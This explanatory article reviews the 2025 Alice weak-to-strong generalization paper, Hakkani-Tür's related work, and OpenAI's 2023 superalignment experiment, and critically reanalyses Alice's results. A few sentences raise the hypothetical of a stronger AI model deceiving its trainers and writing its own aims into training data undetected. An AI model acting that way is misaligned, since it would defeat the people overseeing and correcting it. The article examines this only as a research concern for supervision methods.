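# The 2025 Alice paper on weak-to-strong generalization and Dilek Hakkani-Tür's connection to it

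## Who wrote the Alice paper, and Hakkani-Tür's work with its authors

Alice is a method for training a language model with help from a weaker one. Shujin Wu, Cheng Qian, Yi R. Fung, Paul Pu Liang and Heng Ji described it in the April preprint *Alice* (2025) as a contribution to research on weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers use that term for their observation that a strong model (the student) trained on the imperfect answers of a weak model (the teacher) can outperform the teacher.

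Researchers study weak teachers training stronger students, the reverse of the usual arrangement, to learn how to make AI systems do what people intend once the systems are much more capable than the people overseeing them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called this problem superalignment in 2023. A human checking such a system's work would be in the weak teacher's position. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) used a small model in place of the human, and Alice builds on that experiment.

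Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is not a listed author of Alice. She co-wrote an earlier paper with four of Alice's five authors, and Alice cites it.

### The author list

Wu posted two versions of Alice on arXiv, a server for papers not yet peer reviewed, on 9 and 11 April 2025. The second version lists the five names above. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists the same five in its record of Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Alice*. As of December 2025, that record covered only the preprint, and no conference version with a longer author list has been found.

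The dblp publication list *Dilek Hakkani-Tür* did not include Alice on 19 May 2025 either, but that is weak evidence by itself. The newest preprint on the list at that point went online slightly before Alice did, so the list may have been out of date. Alice's author line is better evidence. The paper's claims about supervising AI are those of its five authors and can't be taken as her views.

Hakkani-Tür works on conversational AI (systems that hold a dialogue with people) and has been a professor at Illinois since 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Dilek Hakkani-Tür* profile. Before that, she worked mostly in industry research, at AT&T Labs, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's Alexa group, according to the University of Illinois' *Dilek Hakkani-Tur* page.

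The research statement on her university page is about dialogue systems and agents that carry out tasks. It mentions neither weak-to-strong generalization nor superalignment, and web searches turned up no public statement by her on either. Some of her recent research is relevant to whether one model can supervise another. Her page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, lists *DialDefer* (2026), a study of language models as judges. Parisa Rabbani, Hakkani-Tür and their co-authors found that a model's verdict on a claim can change when the prompt attributes the claim to a speaker instead of simply stating it. On their measure, the shift averaged 15.9 percentage points across five models, while overall accuracy changed by less than two points, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the shift.

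### The paper in Alice's bibliography

Wu, Fung, Qian and Ji wrote the earlier joint paper, *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction* (Wu, Fung and colleagues, 2024), with Hakkani-Tür and Jeonghwan Kim while Wu was an intern at Illinois. It is about how to get a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) to adapt to the person it is talking to. It came out in January 2025 in the proceedings of COLING, a computational linguistics conference, as Wu, Fung and colleagues (2025). *Alice* cites it in passing for the remark that language models may outperform humans in many applications, which is slightly odd because the paper does not compare models with humans.

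Developers usually train chatbots to meet general standards such as helpfulness and honesty. Wu and colleagues wanted a model that would also learn what a particular user likes from the conversation. In their example, an outgoing parent with a background in art gradually gets livelier replies, suggestions for exhibitions and questions about her daughter.

Training for this takes many conversations with many kinds of people, which the team generated artificially. They wrote 20 user profiles by hand and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write more in batches of 20. A filter discarded any profile too similar to an existing one, and the pool levelled off at 330. The team used the same procedure to produce 71 personalities, then randomly paired profiles with personalities to create 3,310 personas.

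Four models then wrote conversations together. One played the user, and another noted which of the persona's traits had come out so far. A third answered the user with those traits in view, and a fourth answered without them. The answer written with the traits counted as "preferred" and the other as "rejected". One of the two, picked at random, continued the conversation, which ran for up to ten rounds. Wu and colleagues trained four open models first on the preferred answers and then on the pairs, using a technique that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

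For the test, GPT-4o played 100 new personas for ten rounds each and rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the persona. These are the average ratings that Wu and colleagues reported, with the relative gains worked out from them:

| Model | Before training | After training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.81 | 4.76 | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.42 | 4.18 | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.51 | 4.21 | 20% |
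| OLMo-7B | 2.89 | 4.65 | 61% |

The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 32.0%, follows from these numbers, though OLMo does a lot of the lifting. The other three models average about 22%. (The paper's running text puts Qwen2's starting score at 4.67, but only the 3.81 in its results table fits the headline figure.)

The four trained models probably learned less about the user during the conversation than the averages suggest. They gained 1.04 points on average over the whole conversation, but they had already gained 1.00 in the first reply, after seeing only one message. That message does contain some information about the user, since the simulated user writes in character. There is also some sign of later adaptation, as Mistral's lead over its untrained version grew from 0.45 points in the first round to 0.92 in the tenth. But much of what the models learned looks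 like a generally more attentive style, which most of the personas would have liked.

GPT-4o also wrote the training data, simulated the users and served as the judge. Wu and colleagues checked its judging against three human annotators and found strong agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.789, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That makes the ratings more credible, but the users were still simulated. The experiment also did not test weak-to-strong generalization, because GPT-4o, which wrote the training answers, is stronger than any of the four models trained on them.

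### A small model that steers a large one

Another of Hakkani-Tür's papers comes closer to Alice, at least on the surface. In Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024), *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, which she wrote with three Illinois colleagues, a small model guides a much larger one. The practical problem is that someone may want a large model to write emails the way they would write them, but have only a modest collection of old emails and no means of retraining the large model, which may sit on a company's servers. Shashidhar and colleagues leave the large model alone and train a small one that can run on the user's own machine. It works like this:

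1. The large model boils each of the user's real texts down to bullet points, which stand in for the request the user might have typed.
2. The large model writes its own version from the bullet points, knowing nothing about the user.
3. The large model compares its version with the real text and writes rules, in plain language, that would close the gap.
4. The small model trains on the requests and the matching rules until it can write suitable rules for new requests.
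5. When a new request comes in, the small model writes the rules, and the large model answers with both the request and the rules in front of it.

The small model was Llama-3-8B. The team tried Llama-3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the large model, on Enron emails, *New Yorker* articles and Amazon product reviews. GPT-4o and human judges then picked whichever output was closer to what the person had written. The steered version won 74.1% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 84.5% of the human ones against the same large model without rules. It won 62.0% and 73.4% against a large model with a few sample texts in its prompt, which is the simple method most people would try first.

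The method seems to capture individual style. The team trained five small models, each on one Enron employee's emails, and tested every model on all five employees. Each model generally did best on the employee it was trained on. It is less clear that step 2 is worth the extra work. When Shashidhar and colleagues skipped the draft and had the large model derive rules from the real text alone, the full method still won 63.4% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o, but only 52.0% of those judged by humans, which is close to chance.

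Using a small model to steer a large one only loosely resembles having a weak overseer supervise a stronger system. The rules come from the large model (step 3), so during training the small model learns from the large one. The large model never trains on the small model's output, whereas a student in weak-to-strong generalization does train on its weaker supervisor's output. The small model contributes knowledge of how this person writes, which can be checked against the person's own texts. Someone overseeing a far more capable system would have to judge answers they could not have produced themselves, often with nothing to check them against. They also couldn't assume that the system would follow their rules, an assumption built into the steering method.

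### A model that trains on what it is unsure about

Hakkani-Tür has kept working with Qian and Ji since Alice. The most relevant paper is *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in Findings of ACL 2026 as *TT-SI*, short for test-time self-improvement. It is about agents, models that complete tasks by calling software tools, and it shares with Alice the idea that a model's uncertainty is useful information for training.

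Ordinary training happens before anyone uses the model. TT-SI adds a small dose of training at the moment a question arrives, and only if the model seems unsure. To decide that, the procedure scores each action the model could take by how probable the model finds it, scales the scores so that they add up to 1, and subtracts the second-highest from the highest:

u = p₁ − p₂

A small u means that the top two options have similar scores. If the best action scores 0.60 and the runner-up 0.30, u is 0.30, which is below the team's threshold of 0.95, so the question counts as uncertain. With scores of 0.98 and 0.01, u is 0.97 and the model answers directly. For an uncertain question, the model writes a similar question and answers it without being given any correct answers, trains briefly on that one example, answers the original question and then goes back to its old settings.

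Acikgoz and colleagues tested this on four sets of tool-use tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Average accuracy rose by 5.48 percentage points, from 54.66% to 60.14%, with gains of between 4 and just over 6 points on each set. (The preprint's text gives the higher average as 65.62%, which matches neither its results table nor the stated gain.) A larger model with 7 billion parameters gained less on the one set where the team tried it, rising from 80.95% to 83.97%.

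On the same set, SealTool, conventional training on about 13,000 examples reached 70.20%, while TT-SI got the small model to 72.43% with 190 examples it had written itself. TT-SI uses far less data, but it requires a separate round of training for every uncertain question, while the user waits. The uncertainty threshold caught 96% of the questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, but it also flagged 53% of those the model would have got right. Skipping the uncertainty check and training on all 294 questions gave 73.47%, so the check mainly reduces computation.

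This group has worked before on agents that can identify gaps in their own knowledge. In *SMART* (2025), listed in an earlier copy of Hakkani-Tür's ACL Anthology page, *Dilek Hakkani-Tur*, she, Qian, Ji and others trained agents to recognise when they could answer from memory instead of using a tool. Tool use fell by 24%, and performance improved.

TT-SI and Alice use uncertainty in different ways, though. Alice gives the student model the teacher's uncertainty, expressed in words. TT-SI has no teacher, and it reduces the model's uncertainty about its own answer to a number that switches training on or off. Acikgoz and colleagues also tried a version in which GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, wrote the practice questions, and the average gain rose to 6.42 points. Superalignment research needs the reverse, a way for a weaker model to help a stronger one. Without outside help, TT-SI can only draw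 out what is already in the model's weights. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that practising on its own examples won't teach the model a fact it never learned.

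## How Alice changes OpenAI's 2023 experiment

Alice reworks an experiment that Collin Burns and eleven colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team published in December 2023 as the team's first paper. Companies train chatbots by having people rate their answers, then making the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The team worried that this method would fail when raters could not tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI argued that if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, people could not reliably check whether the code was safe to run, or whether the model was answering questions about it honestly.

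Nobody had a model like that to experiment on, so the team had a small model supervise a larger one. This also made the research easier, because experiments run quickly when no people have to label anything, and researchers can measure how well the supervision worked on tasks with known answers.

### Measuring weak supervision

The team had some reason for optimism because a large student model has usually learned a lot about a task from its training text. The teacher may only need to get the student to use what it has already learned. But the student may instead learn to predict the teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

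For the language tasks, OpenAI split each dataset in half. The small model trained on the first half with ground-truth labels, the correct answers supplied with the dataset. It then labelled the second half, which it had not seen, and the large model trained on those labels. The team compared three scores on separate test questions:

- **Weak performance** is the teacher's accuracy.
- **Weak-to-strong performance** is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels.
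- **The strong ceiling** is the student's accuracy if it trains on ground-truth labels instead.

From these they calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. In a side experiment on classifying images, the teacher, a 2012 model called AlexNet, got 56.6% of the images right. One student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with the correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. A high PGR can just mean that there was little gap to close. A second student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 0.58 because it reached only 63.7% with the correct ones.

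### What OpenAI found

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The models were tested on three kinds of task. For the language tasks, the team turned 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, which used data from ChatGPT's training, the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

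| Task | Share of the gap closed by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on chat text, ignoring the human ratings |

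Students beat their teachers in almost all cases, but OpenAI concluded that simple training on human judgements would probably not be enough for superhuman models. The reward modelling result is the most worrying, because companies use reward models to turn human preferences into a training signal for chatbots. In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model did zero-shot, meaning without any examples or training for the task.

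The confidence loss (a "loss" is the quantity that training tries to reduce) lets the student disagree with its teacher. Ordinary training pushes the student's prediction towards the teacher's label. OpenAI pushed it towards a mixture instead:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own yes-or-no verdict

For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose α has reached 0.75, the teacher puts the probability of "yes" at 0.3, and the student favors "yes", which counts as 1. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training moves the student towards "yes" even though the teacher's label favors "no". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than simple training.

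In bootstrapping, the smallest model teaches a somewhat larger one, which labels new examples for the next, and so on up to the largest. Using two intermediate model sizes helped considerably in chess, where a wide gap between teacher and student hurt performance most. OpenAI saw only small gains on the language tasks in early trials, and none in reward modelling.

### Where the comparison with humans breaks down

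OpenAI listed two main ways its set-up might make the problem look easier than it is. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so a model trained on human judgements might learn to give the answer a human would give, even when it could give a better one. The students in the experiment weren't especially good at copying their teachers, and the larger ones copied fewer mistakes.

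To test what happens when the teacher is easy to copy, the team added the teacher's answer to the end of every question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The confidence loss barely helped, with an average of 0.046 instead of around 0.8. Teachers with the same accuracy can also produce very different students, depending on the kind of mistakes they make. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but a student can learn a systematic error as if it were part of the task.

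The other problem is that the models' training data probably included human answers to similar questions. That may have made the models' knowledge easy to bring out, but a future model won't have superhuman answers to train on, because nobody will have written them. The image experiment offers some reassurance, because its students had never been trained on image labels before and still beat AlexNet.

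OpenAI also said that its wider plan for superalignment assumed, among other things, that a base model would have no long-term goals of its own and therefore wouldn't be deceiving its trainers. The team did not think this was necessarily true, and wanted researchers to test it.

### What Alice does differently

*Alice* calls the older approach "passive learning" because the student trains on the teacher's flawed demonstrations without being able to draw on its own knowledge. That describes simple training well, but it fits the confidence loss less well, since that method gives the student's own predictions up to three quarters of the weight. In the form OpenAI used, however, the confidence loss relies on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", so it doesn't transfer easily to questions with written answers. Alice lets the student use its own knowledge on those questions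 too.

The start is familiar. The teacher trains on the first half of the data with ground-truth labels, but it also learns from a chain of thought, the reasoning written out step by step before the answer. Where a dataset has no human-written reasoning, the teacher generates its own, and Wu's team keeps only the chains that end in the right answer. (Some of those will have got there by bad reasoning, which the filter can't detect.)

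The teacher then answers each question in the second half 100 times. An embedding model represents each response as a list of numbers, which are used to group similar responses into clusters. One response from the largest cluster becomes the teacher's answer. The more confident the teacher is, the more of its responses should fall in the same cluster.

A separate model compares responses from the different clusters and writes an uncertainty statement, which describes what the teacher is unsure about. Its prompt specifies one to three sentences in the first person, as if the teacher were speaking, or "N/A" if the responses are much the same. The statement must not reveal that there was more than one response. The prompt's example is about an actress in the film *Sky High*. The responses give three different names, and the statement offers the second and third as possible alternatives to the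 first.

Wu helped develop this step in earlier work, *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to describe their uncertainty. *SaySelf* took 100 responses per question, grouped those that met a similarity threshold of 0.9 and used GPT-4 to summarise the disagreements. (*Alice* describes grouping responses whose similarity is *below* a threshold, presumably a slip, since that would group unlike answers.) *SaySelf* also converted cluster size into a confidence score, so an answer from a cluster of 40 scored 4 out of 10. *Alice* has no such score, and neither of its prompts includes the cluster sizes, so the student gets no direct information about whether an answer came up 90 times or 35.

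The model that writes the statements appears in the paper as "Qwen2.5-70B-Instruct". The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but none with 70 billion, so the paper probably means the 72B model. The 72B model is about ten times the size of the 7B student, which makes it an odd choice for a test of weak supervision.

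The student then receives a prompt containing the question, its earlier zero-shot answer, the teacher's answer and the uncertainty statement. It can keep its own answer, adopt the teacher's or write a new one, but it must give a step-by-step solution. It must not reply that it doesn't know or mention the teacher's material. Finally, the student is trained on these answers.

The prompt refers to the teacher only as "another model", without identifying it as the weaker of the two, so the student has to evaluate the teacher's advice on its content.

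OpenAI's experiment already passed on some of the teacher's uncertainty. The labels in its language tasks were probabilities, which distinguished a confident "yes" from a hesitant one. The team also tried keeping only the teacher's most confident labels, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. (*Trust Functions* (2026) revisits this idea with a trained predictor of which labels are right.) Alice adds details about the teacher's uncertainty, namely which step it is unsure of or which other answers it might have given.

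### Two worked examples

*Alice* illustrates this with a school maths problem. John can squat 135 pounds, and training adds 265. A magical bracer then increases his strength by 600%. How much can he lift?

The teacher adds 135 and 265 and gets 300. It then multiplies by three, for no clear reason, and answers 900 pounds. According to the uncertainty statement, the teacher is unsure how to apply the 600%, which could be a direct multiplication or an amount to add on top. The student gets both steps right:

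135 + 265 = 400

600% of 400 = 2,400

400 + 2,400 = 2,800

The statement covers the percentage but not the addition, so the student found the addition mistake without being told about it. Wu's team takes this as evidence that the student combines the teacher's knowledge with its own abilities. But the example leaves out the student's zero-shot answer. If that was already 2,800, the teacher contributed nothing. This is plausible because a model that can spot an addition mistake might well have solved the whole problem alone.

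The other example makes a better case for the uncertainty statement. When asked which Apple media player can stream to a television, the teacher answers the iPod, but its uncertainty statement mentions the Apple TV as another possibility, and the student correctly picks that. A plain label would have passed on only the wrong answer, though the student may have produced the right answer anyway.

### From 1.5B to 3B to 7B

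When the teacher is much weaker than the student, Alice can work in stages, which Wu's team calls a cascade. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters first teaches a 3B model by the procedure above. The 3B model then teaches a 7B model, supplying its own answers and uncertainty statements.

Alice's cascade is OpenAI's bootstrapping with more information passed from teacher to student at each step. Bootstrapping only works if the model in the middle is a good teacher, and a model that has learned its own teacher's mistakes will pass some of them on. When Wu's team tried a cascade with the older method, the 7B model ended up worse than when an ordinary 3B model taught it directly, but with Alice it ended up better. They attribute this to the first stage, which produces a better 3B model than an ordinary one under Alice but not under the older method.

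The Alice paper concludes that a small teacher could keep supervising larger and larger models. That goes far beyond this experiment, in which the 7B model is less than five times the size of the 1.5B one. OpenAI's models differed by a factor of millions in computing power, and its plan for superalignment allowed for a gap of perhaps ten thousand.

### Less control for the teacher

Alice keeps the main parts of the 2023 design. A small model still stands in for the human and learns from ground-truth labels that the student isn't trained on, and the student is still compared with the strong ceiling. The main change is that the student writes its own training data and can ignore its teacher entirely, whereas OpenAI's confidence loss always gave the teacher's label at least a quarter of the weight.

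Having the student write its own training data makes sense if it knows more than the teacher and is trying to answer correctly. It is less reassuring as a model of superalignment, where part of the worry is that a system might not be trying to do what people want. A student with other aims could write them into the data, and nothing in the procedure would catch it. Alice therefore depends even more than the 2023 method on the assumption that the strong model isn't deceiving anyone.

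OpenAI's two caveats also apply to Alice. First, the student sees the teacher's answer in its prompt, which looks like the setup that reduced PGR to almost nothing in 2023. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's students had to reproduce the answer they were shown, while Alice's are free to reject it. But a student that usually deferred to its teacher would end up training on the teacher's mistakes. Second, OpenAI suspected that what models have already read helps prompting more than it helps training, and preferred training partly for that reason, whereas Alice's central step is a prompt.

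### The limits its authors admit

Wu's team points out that Alice relies heavily on an accurate account of the teacher's uncertainty. If the statement misses what the teacher doesn't know, the student gets poor guidance. Alice detects uncertainty by looking for disagreement among the teacher's 100 responses, so it would miss a mistake the teacher makes every time. The statement would be "N/A", and the wrong answer would reach the student without a warning. OpenAI found that systematic mistakes like this were the easiest for a student to pick up.

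Another limit is that the teacher and student have only one exchange. *Alice* describes a better arrangement in which the teacher states its doubts, the student proposes a solution, and the teacher assesses it and gives feedback until they agree. The team tried a two-turn version but dropped it after unpromising early results. In the current version, the teacher never sees what the student does with its advice, which is a pity because checking a stronger system's work is what a human overseer would most need to do.

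The cascade has only two stages. Wu's team expects wider gaps between the weak and strong models to need more stages, but says it was limited by computing power and a shortage of models in different sizes. Computing power was probably the bigger obstacle, since the Qwen Team had released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, including 14B and 32B models that could have extended the cascade.

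## What Alice's experiments show

Wu's team tested Alice on two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. In the Qwen family, a 1.5B model taught a 3B model directly and a 7B model through the cascade. In the Llama family, a 1B model taught a 3B model directly and an 8B model through the cascade. Each of these four pairings faced four sets of questions:

- **HotpotQA** has questions that require combining facts from more than one source.
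- **TriviaQA** has trivia questions.
- **GSM8K** has school maths problems told as short stories.
- **ARC-Challenge** has multiple-choice questions from school science exams, which *Alice* counts as logical reasoning.

The team compared Alice with two versions of OpenAI's method. In one, the student trains only on the teacher's answers, and in the other it also trains on the teacher's reasoning. Training on answers alone works very badly for maths, because the student learns to give a number without any working. The two Llama students trained this way got less than 6% of GSM8K right, while their teacher got 29.10%. Wu's team calculated its headline gains against the version with reasoning, which is the fairer comparison, and "older method" below means that version.

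The Llama pairings produced both the largest gains and the one comparison in the main results that Alice lost (all figures are percentages of questions answered correctly):

| Student and dataset | Teacher | Older method | Alice | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HotpotQA | 15.84 | 25.56 | 22.09 | 19.05 |
| Llama 3B, TriviaQA | 33.04 | 57.76 | 59.91 | 52.18 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 29.10 | 40.03 | 68.91 | 54.03 |
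| Llama 3B, ARC-Challenge | 53.84 | 61.89 | 75.02 | 72.61 |
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA | 15.84 | 26.64 | 27.08 | 25.20 |
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | 33.04 | 62.38 | 68.91 | 63.74 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 29.10 | 45.64 | 77.91 | 64.22 |
| Llama 8B, ARC-Challenge | 53.84 | 64.11 | 81.95 | 74.58 |

### Where the headline gains come from

*Alice* reports gains of 4.0% on knowledge questions (HotpotQA and TriviaQA together), 22.62% on maths and 12.11% on logical reasoning in its abstract. These are average gains in percentage points, although the paper's introduction calls them relative gains. On GSM8K, Alice beat the older method by 14.56 points with the 3B Qwen student, 14.77 with the 7B Qwen, 28.88 with the 3B Llama and 32.27 with the 8B Llama, an average of 22.62. The corresponding relative gains would average about 48%, so the wrong label understates the improvement.

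Much of the average maths gain came from the Llama students, who gained about twice as much as the Qwen students. They also had more room to improve, since the older method left them at 40% and 46%, while the Qwen students reached 58% and 64%. But on knowledge questions the Llama students gained only 1.4 points on average, which means the Qwen students must have gained between six and seven.

Alice's loss came on HotpotQA, where the 3B Llama student scored 22.09%, against 25.56% with the older method. No model reached 30% on this dataset in any of the reported Llama runs, so one possible explanation is that the student knew too little to correct its teacher. Alice also trailed on HotpotQA in a side experiment where a 3B Qwen model taught the 7B one directly, with 27.59% against the older method's 28.55%.

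### Scores above the ceiling

The share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) would normally fall between 0 and 1. For the 3B Qwen student on GSM8K, the teacher scored 48.18% and the strong ceiling was 61.26%. The older method reached 57.71% and Alice 72.27%, so:

Older method: (57.71 − 48.18) / (61.26 − 48.18) = 9.53 / 13.08 ≈ 0.73

Alice: (72.27 − 48.18) / (61.26 − 48.18) = 24.09 / 13.08 ≈ 1.84

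Taken literally, a PGR of 1.84 means the student learned far more with a weak teacher's help than it did from the correct answers. Alice beat the ceiling in all eight Llama comparisons, so this isn't a fluke of one pairing. The ceiling was probably too low, though Wu's team presents the result as a strength of the method.

For HotpotQA, TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge, the ceiling model seems to have trained on bare answers, while Alice's students trained on step-by-step solutions. The comparison therefore mixes the quality of the supervision with the benefit of reasoning before answering. Scoring probably widened the difference, because on these three datasets a response counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, which favours longer responses. If the right answer were the Apple TV, a student that discussed both the iPod and the Apple TV and then settled on the iPod would still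 be marked correct.

The ceiling is low enough that the older method beat it in six of the eight comparisons on knowledge questions, even though that method's students simply trained on a weak teacher's reasoning and answers, including the mistakes.

GSM8K is different because it comes with human-written solutions, which the ceiling model could train on. But training on human solutions can hurt a model that can already do school maths. Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried this on five small models, including the 3B members of both families. The models averaged 78.06% on GSM8K before training on human solutions and 65.73% after, and their responses became about half as long.

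The source of the training solutions affects how well a model performs. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model scored 44.2% on GSM8K after training on the dataset's own solutions and 62% after training on GPT-4's. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a likely reason. A model's own valid responses are close to what it would normally write, so training on them changes its parameters very little. Training on human solutions changes the model more, and it can lose skills in the process.

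### How good was the student to begin with?

The most important number missing from the results tables is the student's accuracy before any of this training. It would have been easy to measure, because Alice's procedure collects a zero-shot answer from the student for every training question.

Published scores for the same instruction-tuned models (versions their developers had already trained to follow instructions) give a rough idea. The Llama scores below come from Meta's model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Model Information*. The GSM8K score for the 3B Qwen model comes from Munkhbat and colleagues, and the ARC-Challenge score for the 7B Qwen model comes from Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025).

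| Student and dataset | After Alice | Published score | Worked examples in the published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, GSM8K | 72.27 | 84.4 | None |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 68.91 | 77.7 | 8 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 77.91 | 84.5 | 8 |
| Llama 3B, ARC-Challenge | 75.02 | 78.6 | None |
| Llama 8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.95 | 83.4 | None |
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge | 90.09 | 90.1 | 10 |

Alice did not beat the published score in any of these six cases, and on GSM8K it fell 7 to 12 points short. The older method did far worse. It left the 8B Llama student at 45.64% on GSM8K, almost 39 points below Meta's reported score for the same model. If the published scores are a fair guide, the older method badly damaged the students' maths and Alice avoided most of that damage, which is a much smaller achievement than improving their maths.

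The comparison is rough because the tests used different prompts and possibly different scoring rules, but the worked examples probably don't explain much of the difference. The 3B Llama model got 77.7% on GSM8K with eight of them and 77.3% with none when Munkhbat and colleagues tested it. On ARC-Challenge it did slightly worse with ten examples (76.1%, in the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*) than with none.

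Wu's team may also have used a harsher test. Their 1B Llama teacher scored 29.10% on GSM8K after training on ground-truth labels, while the model card that NVIDIA reproduces lists 44.4% for the released model. Either the training hurt the teacher too, or their test gives every model a lower score. Scoring the untrained students on the same test would show which.

Replacing the ceilings in the PGR formula with the published GSM8K scores lowers Alice's PGR from 1.84 to 0.67 for the 3B Qwen student, from 1.60 to 0.82 for the 3B Llama and from 1.39 to 0.88 for the 8B Llama. The students could apparently reach the published scores with no supervision at all, so these results are less respectable than they would be if the scores were what the students could reach with perfect supervision.

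This matters more for Alice than it would have for OpenAI's main experiment, whose base models still had abilities for a teacher to bring out. Meta and Alibaba had already trained Alice's students to answer questions, which had presumably brought out much of their ability in school maths. The students did end up better than their teachers, as the definition of weak-to-strong generalization requires, but they were probably better before the experiment started.

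### Training without a teacher

The other missing control is a student that trains on its own answers without a teacher. It would show how much of Alice's gain comes from the teacher's advice and how much from the student writing its own training data. There is good reason to think writing its own data matters a lot.

Munkhbat and colleagues ran something close to this control, but their aim was to get models to reason more briefly. Each model answered every training question 16 times, and the team trained it on the shortest correct answer to each. After this training, average accuracy on GSM8K was 77.12%, almost the same as before and 11 points higher than after training on human solutions. On MATH, a harder dataset, the models averaged 46.40% before training, 33.88% after training on human solutions and 47.64% after training on their own.

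Those 11 points are not far below the 14.56 and 14.77 that Alice gained over the older method with the Qwen students. The comparison is only rough, because Munkhbat's team used the correct answers to throw out bad solutions, which Alice's students couldn't do, and the older method trains on a weak model's reasoning, which contains more mistakes than human solutions. Still, a large part of Alice's advantage in maths could come from letting the student write in its own way, whoever the teacher is.

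### What happens when parts of Alice are removed

Wu's team varied the teacher and removed parts of the method, always with the 7B Qwen model as the student. These results reveal more about the teacher's contribution than the main comparison does.

| How the 7B Qwen student learned | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alice (1.5B to 3B to 7B) | 28.83 | 64.08 | 79.16 | 90.09 |
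| Alice without uncertainty statements | 25.86 | 63.04 | 72.66 | 88.96 |
| Alice without the cascade (1.5B to 7B) | 27.68 | 60.48 | 76.78 | 85.44 |
| Alice, 3B Qwen teacher, no cascade | 27.59 | 62.56 | 77.98 | 87.11 |
| Alice, 1B Llama teacher, no cascade | 28.16 | 62.53 | 70.66 | 89.92 |
| Older method with the cascade | 26.31 | 57.19 | 67.53 | 83.36 |

Removing either the uncertainty statements or the cascade lowered accuracy on every dataset. The largest drops were 6.5 points on GSM8K without the uncertainty statements and 4.65 points on ARC-Challenge without the cascade. The paper's tables give no error ranges, but on a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone. The 6.5-point drop is probably real, but several of the one-point differences may not be.

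In the main results, the older method scored 64.39% on GSM8K with the 7B Qwen student, 14.77 points behind Alice. But Alice used the cascade there, and the older method apparently didn't. The last row of the table shows that the older method scored 67.53% with the cascade, which cuts Alice's lead to 11.63 points.

It also complicates the paper's claim that the cascade suits Alice and not the older method. Wu's team based that claim on a comparison with direct teaching by a 3B model, a better teacher than the 1.5B model. If the 64.39% comes from direct teaching by the 1.5B model, as seems likely, the cascade added 3.14 points to the older method on GSM8K and only 2.38 to Alice.

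Replacing the 1.5B Qwen teacher with a 1B Llama model raised the student's scores on three of the four datasets, by between 0.48 and 4.48 points, but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 76.78% to 70.66%. The text of *Alice* nevertheless reports an improvement on all four, which it attributes to the different knowledge that a teacher from another family brings.

A fall was to be expected because the Llama teacher was much worse at maths (29.10% against 48.18%), but the fall was small. A teacher 19 points less accurate made the student only 6 points less accurate, and moving up from the 1.5B Qwen teacher to the 3B one added just 1.2 points. The student's accuracy seems to depend mostly on its own ability, though a bad teacher can lower it somewhat. These results don't rule out that the student would have done better with no teacher than with a bad one.

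Replacing the Qwen model in the middle of the cascade with a Llama model raised every score by less than a point. With the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models as simultaneous teachers, the student scored 2.22 points higher on average than with the 1.5B model alone, but slightly lower than with the cascade on every dataset. Wu's team suggests that two simultaneous teachers may interfere with each other, though most of the differences from the cascade were under a point.

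### The large model that writes the uncertainty statements

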